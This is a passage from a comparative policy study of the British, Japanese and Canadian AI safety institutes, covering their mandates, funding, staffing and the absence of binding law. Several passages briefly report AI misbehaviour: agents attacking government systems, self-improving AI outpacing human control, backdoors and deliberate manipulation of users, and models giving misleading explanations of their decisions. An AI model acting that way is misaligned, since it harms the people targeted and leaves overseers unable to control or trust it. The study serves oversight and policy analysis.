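Two research organisations objected, for different reasons. Michael Birtwhistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British body that studies the effects of data and AI on society, said the government was moving to "a far narrower set of concerns and risks". He was most worried that ministers had explicitly removed bias from the AI Security Institute's remit. The International AI Safety Report had described bias as a well-established harm, and the government had earlier promised to address it through the same institute. He could not see who else would do this work.

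Birtwhistle had a particular reason to notice. Ministers had said in the founding paper that the tests for societal impacts would build on the work of the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, among others. The Centre dated from the Sector Deal period, so Kyle had cut the part of the original mandate with the clearest roots in the ethics work of the strategy years.

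Khlaaf (2025), writing for AI Now, an American research institute, barely mentioned the AI Security Institute's decision to drop bias from its work. She welcomed the possibility that it would examine military uses of frontier AI, since attackers can exploit such models and extract sensitive training data from them. But she feared that "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" in the name of security would give these systems approval before they were ready, and she wanted evaluators to be insulated from partnerships with industry. Birtwhistle was more concerned that the institute would examine too few things.

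On the same day as his statement, Kyle (2025) answered for the government in a letter to Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science committee. He named neither organisation. He wrote that his department was dealing with bias through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, a competition for projects that tackle discrimination in AI systems, and through its work on AI assurance, meaning methods for checking that systems are trustworthy. He added that the new focus matched what the public expected of such an institute.

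This is a weak answer to Birtwhistle's question about who would do the work. The competition had opened in 2023 with up to £400,000, and neither it nor the assurance programme gave anyone the job of testing frontier models for bias, work foreseen in the founding paper. The two men contradicted each other on public opinion, and neither cited a survey. Khlaaf received no answer on independence. Kyle told Parliament that the institute's work was "rooted in the strength of our partnerships" with the leading companies, which is close to the opposite of what she had asked for. He had a practical reason, since the institute had no legal powers and could test unreleased models only if the companies agreed.

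### The plan for a statutory footing

In its 2024 election manifesto, Labour promised binding regulation for "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", and the new government repeated the plan in softer terms in its first legislative programme that July. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said that a bill would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements legally binding and turn the AI Safety Institute into an arm's-length body, funded by ministers but not directed by them day to day.

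People often use "statutory footing" to refer to both of these changes, but the institute could have either without the other. Independence in law would protect it from ministers, because only Parliament could then alter its tasks. This would have prevented Kyle from removing bias from its scope by press release. Powers over companies would let the institute's staff demand a model or a document.

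No bill had appeared by the summer of 2025. On 10 July a member of Parliament asked whether ministers planned to give the institute statutory powers. In *AI Security Institute*, the minister Clark (2025) called AI "the defining opportunity of our generation" and said that existing regulators should regulate most AI systems at the point of use, but she did not directly answer the question. In October a member of the House of Lords asked about "binding regulatory functions". Lloyd (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, gave a similar answer for the government and also listed the risks that the institute studied and laws that already applied, such as those on equality and competition.

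"Most AI systems" was a careful phrase, because regulating at the point of use does not suit every system. It works for a diagnostic tool in a hospital, where the health regulator can inspect both the hospital and the tool. But it does little about a general-purpose model that a company is still testing in its own offices, which is the case the institute was founded for. When asked about such models, both ministers defended the policy for ordinary AI.

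By the autumn of 2026 Britain had another Labour prime minister, Andy Burnham, and his government faced more pressure to legislate. AI agents from American laboratories had attacked government systems in several countries, and an Anthropic researcher had resigned in protest at how companies were behaving. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said at the Labour conference that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), because the country lacked the power supply and data centres to build it and copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier language model there.

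*UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) quotes John Buyers of the law firm CMS, who said that the minister was overstating the position. Copyright holders generally enforce their rights through civil claims, he said, so a developer who copies without permission risks a lawsuit rather than prosecution. Getty Images' case against Stability AI points to a bigger problem with the argument. Getty dropped its claim about training because there was no evidence that the training had happened in Britain. Even a strict British copyright law would do nothing about models trained in California, which are the ones the institute tests.

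On 12 October Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, took a different tone and promised to "legislate wherever necessary", though not to rely on law alone. He compared the institute with the factory inspectorate of 1833, saying that earlier laws to protect children in the mills had achieved little until the state employed inspectors who could enforce them. The comparison weakens the government's position because those inspectors could enter mills, make rules and bring offenders to court, while the institute has no equivalent powers. The institute has more than a hundred technical experts, compared with four inspectors in 1833.

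Cybersecurity legislation may bring a partial change. *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) reported the following day that ministers were planning changes to legislation and new incident response arrangements. Later that month, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) described a clause that the government had added to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The clause would give the government wide discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. If Parliament passes it in that form, the state will gain something close to the power of access that ministers declined to promise in 2025. As Smith describes them, the powers would belong to the government, and the institute would still have no legal independence.

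In November the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) argued for going much further. The committee, whose members come from three parties, found that the country had no legislative framework for frontier AI. It concluded that voluntary cooperation could not guarantee access to models before release, disclosure of incidents, or any action when the institute and a company disagreed about a model's safety. It listed ten gaps in the British system, including the lack of statutory access to models, mandatory incident reporting and any power to halt a deployment. A day earlier, Cavanaugh and Camilleri had warned that the institute's whole way of working, which depends on seeing models before release, was under threat.

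The main practical difficulty, which the committee also recorded, is that American and Chinese firms develop most of the strongest models "outwith the UK's jurisdictional reach". A right to inspect a company in San Francisco does little if the company can ignore it. The European Union deals with this by imposing duties on models sold in its market, wherever they are made. Britain could do the same, but its market is smaller, and a developer that disliked the terms might release its models there late or not at all. Supporters of the voluntary arrangement can reasonably say that the institute has obtained access it might have lost under a weak law. They have more trouble explaining what the government would do if a company stopped cooperating.

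As the title of its report suggests, the committee argued for these powers on grounds of growth. It repeated the adoption argument and added that Britain could become a leading exporter of AI assurance. Sixteen months earlier, Clark had used the economic promise of AI to avoid the question of statutory powers. The competitiveness argument therefore doesn't settle whether to legislate, since it suits both ministers who want to keep regulation light and members of Parliament who want developers to face the power to stop a release.

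### The money and the letter of 2026

The institute's funding increased while the legal question stayed open. On 24 October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for the institute to test new systems and to fund research and technical standards. The Treasury did not say how many years the sum covers, so it cannot simply be added to the annual amount promised in 2023.

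The security part of the package also included £165 million for biosecurity, £70 million for a centre that will use AI to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure, and £60 million for cyber defence. The institute's share of the combined funding for itself and these three items is a little under 30 percent. Most of the biosecurity money will pay for a new AI Biosecurity Lab, which will also receive up to £200 million in credits for using the models of OpenAI and Anthropic, two companies whose models the institute tests. The credits go to the lab, not the institute, but they add to the commercial ties between the government and the firms it examines, which concerned Khlaaf in 2025.

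The Treasury argued, as ministers had in April 2023, that managing the risks would give investors the confidence to build in Britain and "help drive adoption across businesses and public services". The same package included support for chip design in Edinburgh and another £60 million for the Sovereign AI Fund. Three and a half years after the taskforce's launch, the government had again combined national capability, growth and safety in one announcement, although different bodies now spent the money.

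On 29 November the institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, gave the government a much more pessimistic assessment in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), quotes the main findings. The directors wrote that AI companies increasingly use AI to build their next models, and that the prospect of systems that improve themselves without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". They believed, "though remain highly uncertain", that capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They also wrote that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques "will be adequate for substantially more capable systems".

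The letter shows that the institute had not dropped loss of control after its renaming. Kyle had left the subject out of his list in Munich, but it was now the institute's most urgent message. The directors were also willing to say something that would reassure no buyer, even though ministers liked the adoption argument. The letter is weaker evidence that they could publish an unwelcome warning, because Burnham himself asked them to make it public and it supported his plan to put AI at the top of the agenda when Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027.

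Burnham used the letter the next day before a committee of Parliament. He called for international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI, and for independent experts to be able to check whether developers are managing the risks. He also created a Cabinet committee on AI and offered the institute's help to other countries. The Prime Minister's Office wrote in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that the government would also pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Officials describing the bill listed tougher rules for health, energy and water services and for data centres, but left out the clause on AI companies. Burnham asked the developers to be transparent and offered them the institute's evaluations, which they were still free to decline.

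## Japan: a safety institute inside an industrial promotion agency

The Japanese government added a safety institute to an agency that had promoted the software industry since 1970, and the agency kept its earlier work. This is a clearer case of layering than the British one, in which ministers repurposed a seven-month-old taskforce. The Japanese institute spent its first two years mostly writing guides for companies. Its place in an industrial promotion agency is not necessarily the reason, because Japanese ministries had been writing such guides since 2017 and the institute was very short of people and money.

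### Strategies and guidelines before the institute

Prime Minister Shinzo Abe called for a national AI plan in 2016, and a council of officials, researchers and business people produced the AI Technology Strategy in March 2017. It laid out three stages for bringing AI into the economy, from separate uses within each sector to services that link sectors, and gave priority to productivity, health care and transport. The council also coordinated AI research at NICT (communications), RIKEN (basic science) and AIST (industrial technology), three public organisations that later became partners of the safety institute.

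In March 2019 the government adopted the Social Principles of Human-Centric AI, seven general principles that include privacy, security, fairness and innovation. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Fact Sheet of AI Safety in Japan 2024* (2025) says the drafters had in mind "highly complex information systems in general" and did not try to settle which systems count as AI. The principles have no legal force, but the Cabinet still cited them in July 2026 as its reason for promoting innovation while reducing risks.

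AI Strategy 2019, published in June 2019, dealt with education and research. Its best-known target was to be teaching 250,000 students a year by 2025 to apply AI in their own subjects. AI Strategy 2022 aimed to get AI into everyday use and to prepare the country for pandemics and large disasters. The dangers it covered did not come from AI, and the government hoped AI would help people cope with them.

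The AI Strategy Council, formed in May 2023, was the first of these bodies to begin work after ChatGPT's release. It brought together outside experts under Yutaka Matsuo, an AI researcher at the University of Tokyo, to advise the government on generative AI. Its first paper, published that month, made risk one of three main topics of national AI policy, alongside the use of AI and Japan's ability to develop it.

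Meanwhile, the communications ministry published one set of guidelines for AI developers in 2017 and another for users in 2019. The economy ministry, METI, followed in 2021 with guidance on how companies should govern their AI, and its expert group concluded that year that Japan did not need general binding rules for the time being. By 2023, Japan's established approach to AI was non-binding guidance, or soft law, issued by two rival ministries.

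### From announcement to launch in eight weeks

British and American leaders announced their institutes around the Bletchley summit in November 2023. In December the AI project team of the governing Liberal Democratic Party, led by the lawmaker Masaaki Taira, pressed for a Japanese one. Prime Minister Fumio Kishida announced it at the Council's seventh meeting on 21 December, according to the institute's own account of its founding (Japan AI Safety Institute, 2025). The Council also had a draft of the AI Guidelines for Business before it that day. The draft merged the two ministries' older guidance, so its text predates the institute.

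The institute opened on 14 February 2024, the third in the world. METI's "provisional" list of its tasks covered studying standards and methods for evaluating AI safety and working with foreign institutes, but not running evaluations.

The Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), a public body that METI and the Digital Agency oversee, hosted the institute. IPA runs the national examinations for computer engineers and advises companies on cybersecurity. It already had offices, a budget line and a legal identity, so the government could open the institute eight weeks after the announcement without passing a law. Its cybersecurity experience was also relevant, though closer to advising firms than to testing the most advanced models.

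In its 2025 slides, the institute traced its origin to both the Hiroshima AI Process and the British summit. By July 2026, it mentioned only Hiroshima (Japan AI Safety Institute, 2026). That account flatters Japan more, since Japan led the process, but the timing of Kishida's decision fits the summit better.

### Twelve ministries and a small secretariat

The institute's governance has three levels. At the top, a council of senior ministry officials, run by the Cabinet Office, sets the government's policy on AI safety. Below it, a steering committee decides on the institute's projects. The institute's director chairs the committee, and ministry division heads and representatives of the partner bodies attend. The secretariat inside IPA does the daily work.

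Nine ministries and agencies took part at the launch, including the police and the foreign ministry. The health, agriculture and transport ministries had joined by May 2025, bringing the total to twelve. The five partner bodies are IPA itself, NICT, RIKEN, AIST and the National Institute of Informatics (NII). The secretariat began with five teams and grew to six, but by July 2026 it had reorganised into three, one for planning, one for evaluation and research, and one for security.

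Many of the institute's staff are on loan from ministries and companies. The first director, Akiko Murakami, a former IBM researcher, remained a senior executive at the insurer Sompo. The first secretary general, Kenji Hiramoto, also headed the IPA centre that housed the secretariat.

The Japan AI Safety Institute was to do no research of its own. *AI Safety Institute (AISI)*, a set of slides from its first months, describes it as a hub for what companies, universities and public institutes already knew. This design helped the institute publish its first crosswalk eleven weeks after its launch. The crosswalk shows which parts of the American and Japanese guidance on AI risk correspond, so a Japanese company could use work done under one to satisfy the other. The institute could also reach hospitals, farms and car makers through the ministries that already dealt with them, which was harder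 for the British institute because it sat inside a single department.

In its *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026), the institute described itself as a "virtual organization" whose members work under different rules on handling information. It said its many layers of governance made it "difficult to respond flexibly and promptly", and that civil-service pay limits made it hard to hire AI specialists. It contrasted its structure with that of Britain, where one ministry decides on both policy and technical work.

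*AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (Japan's Cabinet Office, 2026), an April 2026 draft plan for strengthening the institute, was harsher. According to the plan, the institute had been unable to build its own evaluation tools or carry out evaluations. It used the public research bodies' results but did not direct their work. For example, NII had built a dataset for making Japanese-language models safer, and the institute had passed it to other countries under its own name. Contractors such as NEC supplied a tool for automatically checking models for harmful answers. The institute also had not examined models for hidden backdoors or deliberate manipulation of users.

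The Cabinet Office had an interest in this verdict, because the governing party had proposed giving it joint control of the institute. Its officials may have understated the work done so far to argue for change. But the institute's own report describes largely the same main weaknesses.

### The 2025 law and the first basic plan

Japan's parliament passed a law on AI in May 2025, and it came fully into force on 1 September. Its full title refers to promoting the research, development and use of AI-related technology. According to an outline by the Foreign Press Center Japan (2025), the law's principles include keeping up research capacity, raising international competitiveness, and transparency so that people develop and use AI properly. The government must write a basic plan and guidelines in line with international norms. It may also study cases in which AI harms people's rights and advise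 companies. Companies have a duty to cooperate with the government's measures, but the law contains no fines.

Lawmakers therefore put the existing soft-law approach into a statute and created a stronger central body, the AI Strategic Headquarters, made up of the whole Cabinet. Officials intend the institute to play a technical role, supporting the government's investigations under Article 16, for instance into deepfakes or bias in hiring, and supplying information that helps stop the spread of high-risk products. This role is closer to enforcement than anything in the institute's first mandate, but under the law the officials who receive its findings can do little more than advise.

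The institute's larger role came from the first AI Basic Plan, which the Cabinet adopted on 23 December 2025 to make Japan "the most AI-friendly country in the world". In the English version (Cabinet Office, 2026), the government promises to evaluate models for general "appropriateness" and security as well as safety, and to roughly double the institute's staff immediately. Asia News Network's *Japanese government plans to double staff tasked with checking AI safety* (2025) had reported the doubling from a draft eleven days before the plan was adopted. According to Adnkronos' *Japan Govt Adopts 1st Basic Plan on AI* (2025), the purpose was to ease public concern about AI.

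Four days before the Cabinet's decision, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi had gone further, telling two ministers to gather people from every ministry, industry and universities, aiming for an institute of 200, the size of the British one. This was the second of six orders. The first was to get more than 100,000 officials using the government's own AI service, and the third was to develop Japanese AI models for robots. She justified the programme by saying that AI directly affects industrial competitiveness and national security.

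### Thirty people, and where the money comes from

The institute had about 30 people when Takaichi gave that order. By its own count, it still had about 30 at the end of March 2026, including part-time staff, compared with about 200 in Britain. The Cabinet Office counted 31 in April, including people who also held posts at IPA or RIKEN. The order to expand "immediately" had therefore added almost no staff in the first three months, although ministries were arranging to lend 13 officials between April and July.

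The staffing targets also don't match. The Cabinet Office plans for 60 people in the 2026 fiscal year and 100 by the 2028 fiscal year, and its roadmap does not include Takaichi's target of 200. If the roadmap is met, the institute would reach half the British size about three years after she set her target.

| Staff | When | Status |
|---|---|---|
| About 30 | December 2025 | Actual |
| 31 | April 2026 | Actual, including people with other posts |
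| 60 | Fiscal year 2026 | Target |
| 100 | Fiscal year 2028 | Target |
| 200 | No date | Prime minister's goal |

The institute's funding has grown much faster than its staff. The institute received ¥380 million in the extra budget for fiscal year 2024. In the extra budget for 2025, the government set aside ¥8.8 billion to strengthen it, about 23 times as much. At the exchange rate the Cabinet used in its basic plan, these sums are about £2 million and £44 million.

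The Cabinet used Britain's initial £100 million as its benchmark. That figure probably overstates what Britain first spent on safety, because ministers had originally meant the money for other purposes, but the real gap was still very large.

Extra budgets pay for projects but do not guarantee salaries in later years. Liberal Democratic lawmakers saw this problem and, on the day of Takaichi's order, asked for a regular operating grant from the Cabinet Office and METI, freedom to pay specialists more than civil servants, and staff on loan from every ministry.

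METI's *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）の抜本的機能強化の推進* (2026), a plan for one project in the 2025 supplementary budget, describes how the project is funded. The Cabinet Office transfers the money to METI, which passes it to IPA as an operating grant, and IPA then hires private companies to do much of the work. The programme behind the project aims to bring research results into society and the market. Officials set targets of one guide, one testing tool, three datasets, one evaluation program and a scheme for certifying AI systems, with a rise in private investment in AI as the intended final result.

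This may not limit the work much, since a good test of whether an AI agent leaks data is useful whatever the official reason for funding it. The list of targets is more revealing, because all five are things a company could use on its own products and none is a finding about a particular model.

### Safety as a way to get AI used

The adoption argument is stronger in Japan than in Britain because Japanese people and firms use AI so little. *AISIへの期待* (Saito, 2026), a Cabinet Office talk to the institute's working group of companies, opened with figures showing that 27 percent of people in Japan used generative AI in 2024, compared with 70 percent in the United States and 81 percent in China. Japan's private investment in AI was $0.93 billion, less than a hundredth of the American total.

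Officials who see the problem this way will naturally want a safety institute to remove obstacles. The Cabinet Office's *人工知能基本計画の改定に向けて* (2026), a discussion paper on revising the basic plan, redefines the institute's purpose as having the knowledge needed to provide trustworthy AI and so making Japan the easiest country in which to develop and use it. Of the institute's three missions, the first is to help spread good AI products, the second is to strengthen Japanese industry through international standards, and the third is to prevent harm to people's lives and to national security.

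One adviser the Cabinet Office consulted told officials to be careful about presenting the work as dispelling people's worries, because the government's job was to explain the risks accurately and let users judge. This is a good objection, since an accurate report of a risk may sometimes make people use AI less.

The emphasis had moved again by the summer. In *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (Japan's Cabinet Office, 2026) of 14 July, the government asked the institute to evaluate frontier AI "from the perspective of deterring events that threaten national security" and to assess how capable models are at cyberattack and defence. It also promised a way to feed the results into ministries' rules and guidelines. The immediate cause of the shift was AI agents that can find software flaws and exploit them with little human help. The plan calls for more technical staff, but its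 governance chapter gives no number. Competitiveness remains the plan's main theme, but hardly any of the new tasks can be explained as a service to cautious buyers.

### Host agency or soft law?

There are two competing explanations for why the institute became a guidance body for business. One is that IPA and METI made it so. Advising companies is a large part of IPA's work, and METI and the institute jointly run the study group that updates the AI Guidelines for Business. In slides from August 2025, the institute placed those guidelines "at the center" of its priorities (Japan AI Safety Institute, 2025). Its working group on practical uses includes more than 30 organisations and covers robots, health care, data quality and certification. A participant in the Cabinet Office's consultations in early 2026 said that for two years the institute had worked hardest on companies' worries about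 AI.

The other explanation is that Japan's government already preferred soft law and would have created a guidance body whichever agency housed it. The dates favour this explanation, because the Social Principles, both ministries' guidelines and the draft that merged them all came before the institute. The communications ministry has no authority over IPA, yet it had written guidance for AI developers four years before METI did. If the government had put the institute in NICT, which belongs to the communications ministry, companies would probably have received similar guides.

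The two explanations overlap, however, because METI wrote part of the soft law and also oversees the host agency. The ministry favoured voluntary guidance, and the institute was placed in an agency that was good at producing it. The Japanese record cannot show how much of the result came from the ministry's policy and how much from the agency's habits.

Soft law also does not fully explain why the institute has not tested models. The British institute cannot compel companies either, but it still tests models before release. Cabinet Office officials attributed the lack of testing to a shortage of people and money, and wrote that the institute had therefore only made guides for companies. Writing a guide takes a few experts and some meetings, whereas testing a frontier model takes engineers, computing power and a developer willing to give access. In October 2025, the institute signed its first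 cooperation agreement with such a developer, Anthropic. The agreement covers sharing methods and building tools.

The shortage was a choice. The government mainly wanted to help companies adopt AI and had said its institute would do no research, so it had little reason to pay for a laboratory. Its policy preference probably shaped the institute's budget as well as its mandate.

Since December 2025 the government has changed the institute's funding and tasks, but the institute remains in IPA and the law still carries no fines. If the institute starts to publish its own evaluations of frontier models under these conditions, neither its host agency nor soft law can have been what stopped it before. The early signs are mixed. Of the 13 officials on loan, the Cabinet Office wanted five to work on sector guidelines, data quality and certification, and three to work on security. It was hiring researchers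 separately. Under its roadmap, the institute will first build a test environment and later assess risks such as models helping with chemical and biological weapons.

The host agency does cause some problems, above all with pay and slow decisions. The Cabinet Office noted that it could become a joint supervisor of the institute's work only if Parliament changed the law. That requirement makes the arrangement awkward to change, but it already existed when the institute opened, so it is not path dependence in Pierson's sense.

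## Canada: a safety programme run through the national research funder

The Canadian government relied on university researchers for its safety institute, and on CIFAR, the research charity that had been funding many of them since 2017, whereas Japan's institute borrowed many of its staff from ministries and companies. In 2024 the Canadian government set aside C$50 million for the institute, and more than half of it went to CIFAR. CIFAR's grant programme was ready well before anyone had decided what the institute would test.

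### Paying for talent

The Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy of 2017 was a plan to attract AI researchers and keep them in the country. Much of the science behind modern AI came from Canadian universities, where Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Richard Sutton worked, but American companies could pay far more. CIFAR used C$125 million over five years to create the Canada CIFAR AI Chairs, which give researchers several years of flexible funding, and to support three research institutes where the chairs work together: Amii in Edmonton, Mila in Montréal and the Vector Institute in Toronto.

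The innovation ministry, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), paid CIFAR through a contribution agreement, and CIFAR dealt with the researchers. Ministers set the purpose and total amount of the funding and left most of the scientific choices to scientists.

In 2021 the government renewed the strategy with C$443.8 million, and this time a large part went to business. ISED and its evaluators report the main shares of the funding.

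| Recipient | C$ million | Years | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR | 208 | 2021–2031 | Chairs, training and research programmes |
| Global Innovation Clusters (five industry networks) | 125 | 2021–2026 | AI projects in companies |
| Amii, Mila and Vector | 60 | 2021–2026 | Helping companies develop and use AI |
| Digital Research Alliance of Canada | 40 | 2022–2027 | Computing power for researchers |
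| Standards Council of Canada | 8.6 | 2021–2026 | AI standards |

The three research institutes were thus required, and paid, to help firms. In late 2024 the government added C$174 million to the strategy, including another C$24 million for this work.

Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's own *Evaluation of the Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2.0* (2025), which covers the renewal up to March 2025, was mostly favourable. Canada had 129 chairs in 2023–24, close to the target of 135 by 2026, and the chairs supervised 310 graduates that year, almost twice the target. The computing project ran one to two years late.

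The results on the strategy's original aim were worse. In 2019 the Paulson Institute, an American research organisation, ranked Canada second in the world for elite AI researchers, with 10 percent of them. By 2022 Canada had dropped to sixth, with 3 percent. The evaluators explained that Canada's research community had grown but other countries' had grown faster. At least by this measure, Canada's talent advantage had shrunk, but ministers relied on it when they launched the safety institute in November 2024. The government's press release still put the country second, with 10 percent.

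In a survey of the chairs, 65 percent said that CIFAR's networks and programmes had influenced the direction of their research, and 42 percent said the research would not have happened without CIFAR's money. The chairs have reason to praise a programme that funds them, but if their answers are even roughly right, CIFAR can change what Canadian AI researchers work on without the ministry hiring anyone. Interviewees gave AI safety as an example of a subject that the chairs could take up quickly because their funding was flexible.

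### An institute in two streams

François-Philippe Champagne, then the innovation minister, first spoke publicly about a Canadian institute at the Bletchley summit in November 2023 (Hemmadi, 2024, *Canada just launched its own AI safety institute*). In April 2024, the government announced C$50 million for AI safety, about 2 percent of a package that also included C$2 billion for computing and C$350 million for adoption (Rutka, 2024, *Federal government announces support for AI priorities*).

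Champagne launched the Canadian AI Safety Institute in Montréal on 12 November 2024. Its small office inside ISED oversees the research agenda and works with foreign institutes. The research is done elsewhere, in two streams.

In the first, investigator-led stream, researchers propose the projects. CIFAR runs it under a C$27 million contribution agreement. The second stream consists of government-directed projects at the National Research Council (NRC), the federal government's research organisation, on priorities such as cybersecurity and joint work with other countries' institutes. ISED arranges this stream through a memorandum of understanding because the NRC is also part of the government. That leaves C$23 million over five years for the NRC and the office together.

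On launch day a senior official told Hemmadi that the government was still deciding which risks the institute would test for, and whether it would try to examine systems before release. The grant programme, though, already had a budget, an administrator and a first list of subjects. Brooks (2024) explained in *Government of Canada announces Canadian AI Safety Institute* that CIFAR would take its initial priorities from the international scientific report on advanced AI that Bengio was leading.

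### Following a dollar

The government announced the C$50 million in April 2024, and in November ISED committed C$27 million of it to CIFAR. By February 2025 CIFAR had appointed two co-directors and a research council and opened a call for Catalyst Grants, typically C$100,000 for a project of up to a year. Applicants had until 27 February (Lowey, 2025, *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers*).

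On 9 June 2025 the institute announced its first ten projects, at C$100,000 each. One grant went to Bengio, who founded Mila. CKPG Today's *Safety institute announces research projects as global focus shifts to AI adoption* (2025) describes his subject as the hidden reasons behind the decisions of large language models. This is a safety problem because a model can give a plausible explanation that isn't the real reason for its answer, and a person who relies on that explanation may misjudge what the model will do next. The other grants funded work on detecting foreign interference, on models that memorise private information from their training data, and on aligning AI with human values, according to an iNFOnews article of the same title.

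The funding therefore took about 14 months to get from the budget announcement to a named project. The institute launched halfway through that period, and CIFAR then needed only seven months to name a project, which is quick for public research money.

In November 2025 CIFAR added two Solution Networks, which are longer collaborations worth up to C$700,000 each. One deals with AI-generated evidence in the courts and the other with AI models that handle some dialects badly. *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* (Davidson, 2026) puts the year's awards at C$2.4 million for 12 projects, the sum of ten small grants and two full-sized networks. That is about 9 percent of CIFAR's C$27 million. Total safety spending was higher, because the C$27 million also helps the three research institutes hire staff scientists for safety work.

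### The same people, and mostly the same subjects

The safety programme drew its leaders, as well as its administrator, from the talent strategy. Both co-directors hold CIFAR chairs. Nicolas Papernot is a computer scientist at Vector, and Catherine Régis is a law professor at the Université de Montréal and a member of Mila. CIFAR drew the nine other members of the research council from the three research institutes, the NRC and the University of British Columbia. They include Elissa Strome, who runs the Pan-Canadian strategy at CIFAR.

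The ministry was getting its advice, priorities and research from the same small community. Bengio, for example, holds a CIFAR chair, founded one of the three institutes, led the report that supplied the programme's first priorities, and received one of its first grants. This is not a sign of favouritism, since most safety programmes in the world would want him.

The funded projects overlap to a fair extent with what CIFAR's scientists already studied, which suggests that the arrangement narrowed the institute's work. Brooks wrote on launch day that the programme would further work Canadian experts had already started, and gave disinformation, privacy and the safe use of AI in health care as examples. The first ten projects included work on disinformation and privacy. In February 2025 the co-directors said they would begin with known and emerging risks, such as deepfakes and bias, and leave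 the longer-term threat to humanity's survival for later. They also ruled out research on AI's environmental effects, to keep the programme focused. Strome told Hemmadi that the immediate problems were urgent but the institute "can't ignore" existential risks.

But CIFAR also widened what the institute could do. A new office of civil servants could hardly have hired Bengio or Papernot, while CIFAR involved more than 55 experts for C$2.4 million. Some of the subjects, such as evidence in court, need lawyers and social scientists as much as engineers.

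CIFAR kept its chairs and training programmes, and ISED kept its business programmes. This is an easy case of layering, because nobody in the old strategy had to give anything up. Researchers who already had CIFAR funding gained a new source of funding.

### What grants cannot do

Grants suit research questions that will still matter in a year, but testing a new model requires engineers who are available the week a company offers access, and an agreement about what they may disclose. Papernot and Régis planned to make the programme's research public and, in general, open source. That is good practice for science, but a company would not accept it for tests of an unreleased model.

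The Canadian institute has done some testing. According to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025), a briefing for the minister, the institute had started 13 projects with the NRC, on subjects including deepfake detection, safe robots, autonomous AI agents and benchmarks for AI models. Canadian staff also joined multilingual tests led by Singapore and the UK, contributing in Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu. The Vector Institute studied the reliability of 11 leading models. But this was mostly research on how to test, or testing shared with others, and the office in ISED had no laboratory comparable to the British one.

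Papernot said cryptography could help with the shortage of testers by moving the cost of testing from the public to the developer, which would have to demonstrate that its system has a given property. This would suit a country with good theorists and a small budget. It is still a research idea, and even a finished method would need somebody with the power to demand the proof.

Matthew da Mota and Duncan Cass-Beggs of the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, were more concerned with the institute's priorities than with testing. In *Initial Takeaways from the Canadian AI Safety Institute Launch* (2024), they asked it to focus on risks so severe that countries can only handle them together, such as loss of control. They also wanted it to fund research on governance, including who should decide whether a company may build a system with dangerous capabilities.

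Their economic argument, unlike the usual one, was that national advantage is a reason to work on the gravest risks. A next-generation model may cost tens of billions of dollars, so Canada is unlikely to produce the next OpenAI, and they thought it might do better to specialise in safety research and in smaller systems that are safe by design. Melika Carroll of Cohere, a Toronto company that develops language models, instead wanted the institute to concentrate on "real-world risk and applications". She said start-ups would more readily submit their products for tests of things customers ask about, such as privacy, security and bias.

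The first year's awards were closer to Carroll's list. CIFAR's main examples at the end of 2025 were a system for spotting disinformation campaigns, safeguards for companion chatbots, and Vector's reliability study. But this is hard to attribute to business, because Canadian researchers were already studying most of these subjects when the institute opened.

### The bill that lapsed

The government presented the institute as one of several measures, along with a voluntary code of conduct for companies that make generative AI and the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which ministers had introduced in 2022 as part of Bill C-27. The Act would have given companies legal duties for "high-impact" AI systems and let the innovation minister order audits or stop the use of a dangerous system.

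The bill never passed. It had stalled in a parliamentary committee by the time the institute opened. About eight weeks later, in January 2025, Prime Minister Justin Trudeau prorogued Parliament, which ended the session and all unfinished bills with it.

The institute's role, as Lowey reported, was to fund research and inform policy, and the Act would not have made it a regulator. But the Act would have let the minister act on what scientists in the same ministry found about the risks. Without it, the minister who received the institute's advice could rely only on the voluntary code. Canada lacked powers over AI companies because of a slow committee, a political crisis and then a choice by the next government, not because of CIFAR.

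Evan Solomon made that choice clear after Prime Minister Mark Carney appointed him to the new post of AI minister in May 2025. According to BetaKit's *Canada’s AI safety institute pledges $1 million to UK counterpart*, he called AI's rapid growth a "crisis moment" for Canada, pressed companies to adopt the technology, and promised rules that would be "light, tight, [and] right". He said he would not revive the Act but would consider which parts to reuse.

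Safety funding continued under Solomon. On 30 July 2025 he announced that the Canadian institute would contribute C$1 million, through CIFAR, to the Alignment Project, an international research fund at the UK institute. The project aims to keep advanced AI systems reliable and responsive to human oversight, and its partners had contributed a total of C$29 million. The Government of Canada (2025) promised in the same announcement that the money would "ensure economic growth".

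The sum equals all ten of the first Catalyst Grants combined. The largest early commitment to the problem of controlling advanced AI therefore came from a minister who talked mostly about adoption, while the scientists had chosen to start with nearer-term risks. The growth language in the press release gives very little indication of the work that was funded.

The institute also signed an agreement with Cohere in 2025 to cooperate on research. Under the same arrangement, Cohere was to help bring AI into government operations, so the government was becoming a customer of a company whose products its safety institute might have to criticise.

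### "AI for All"

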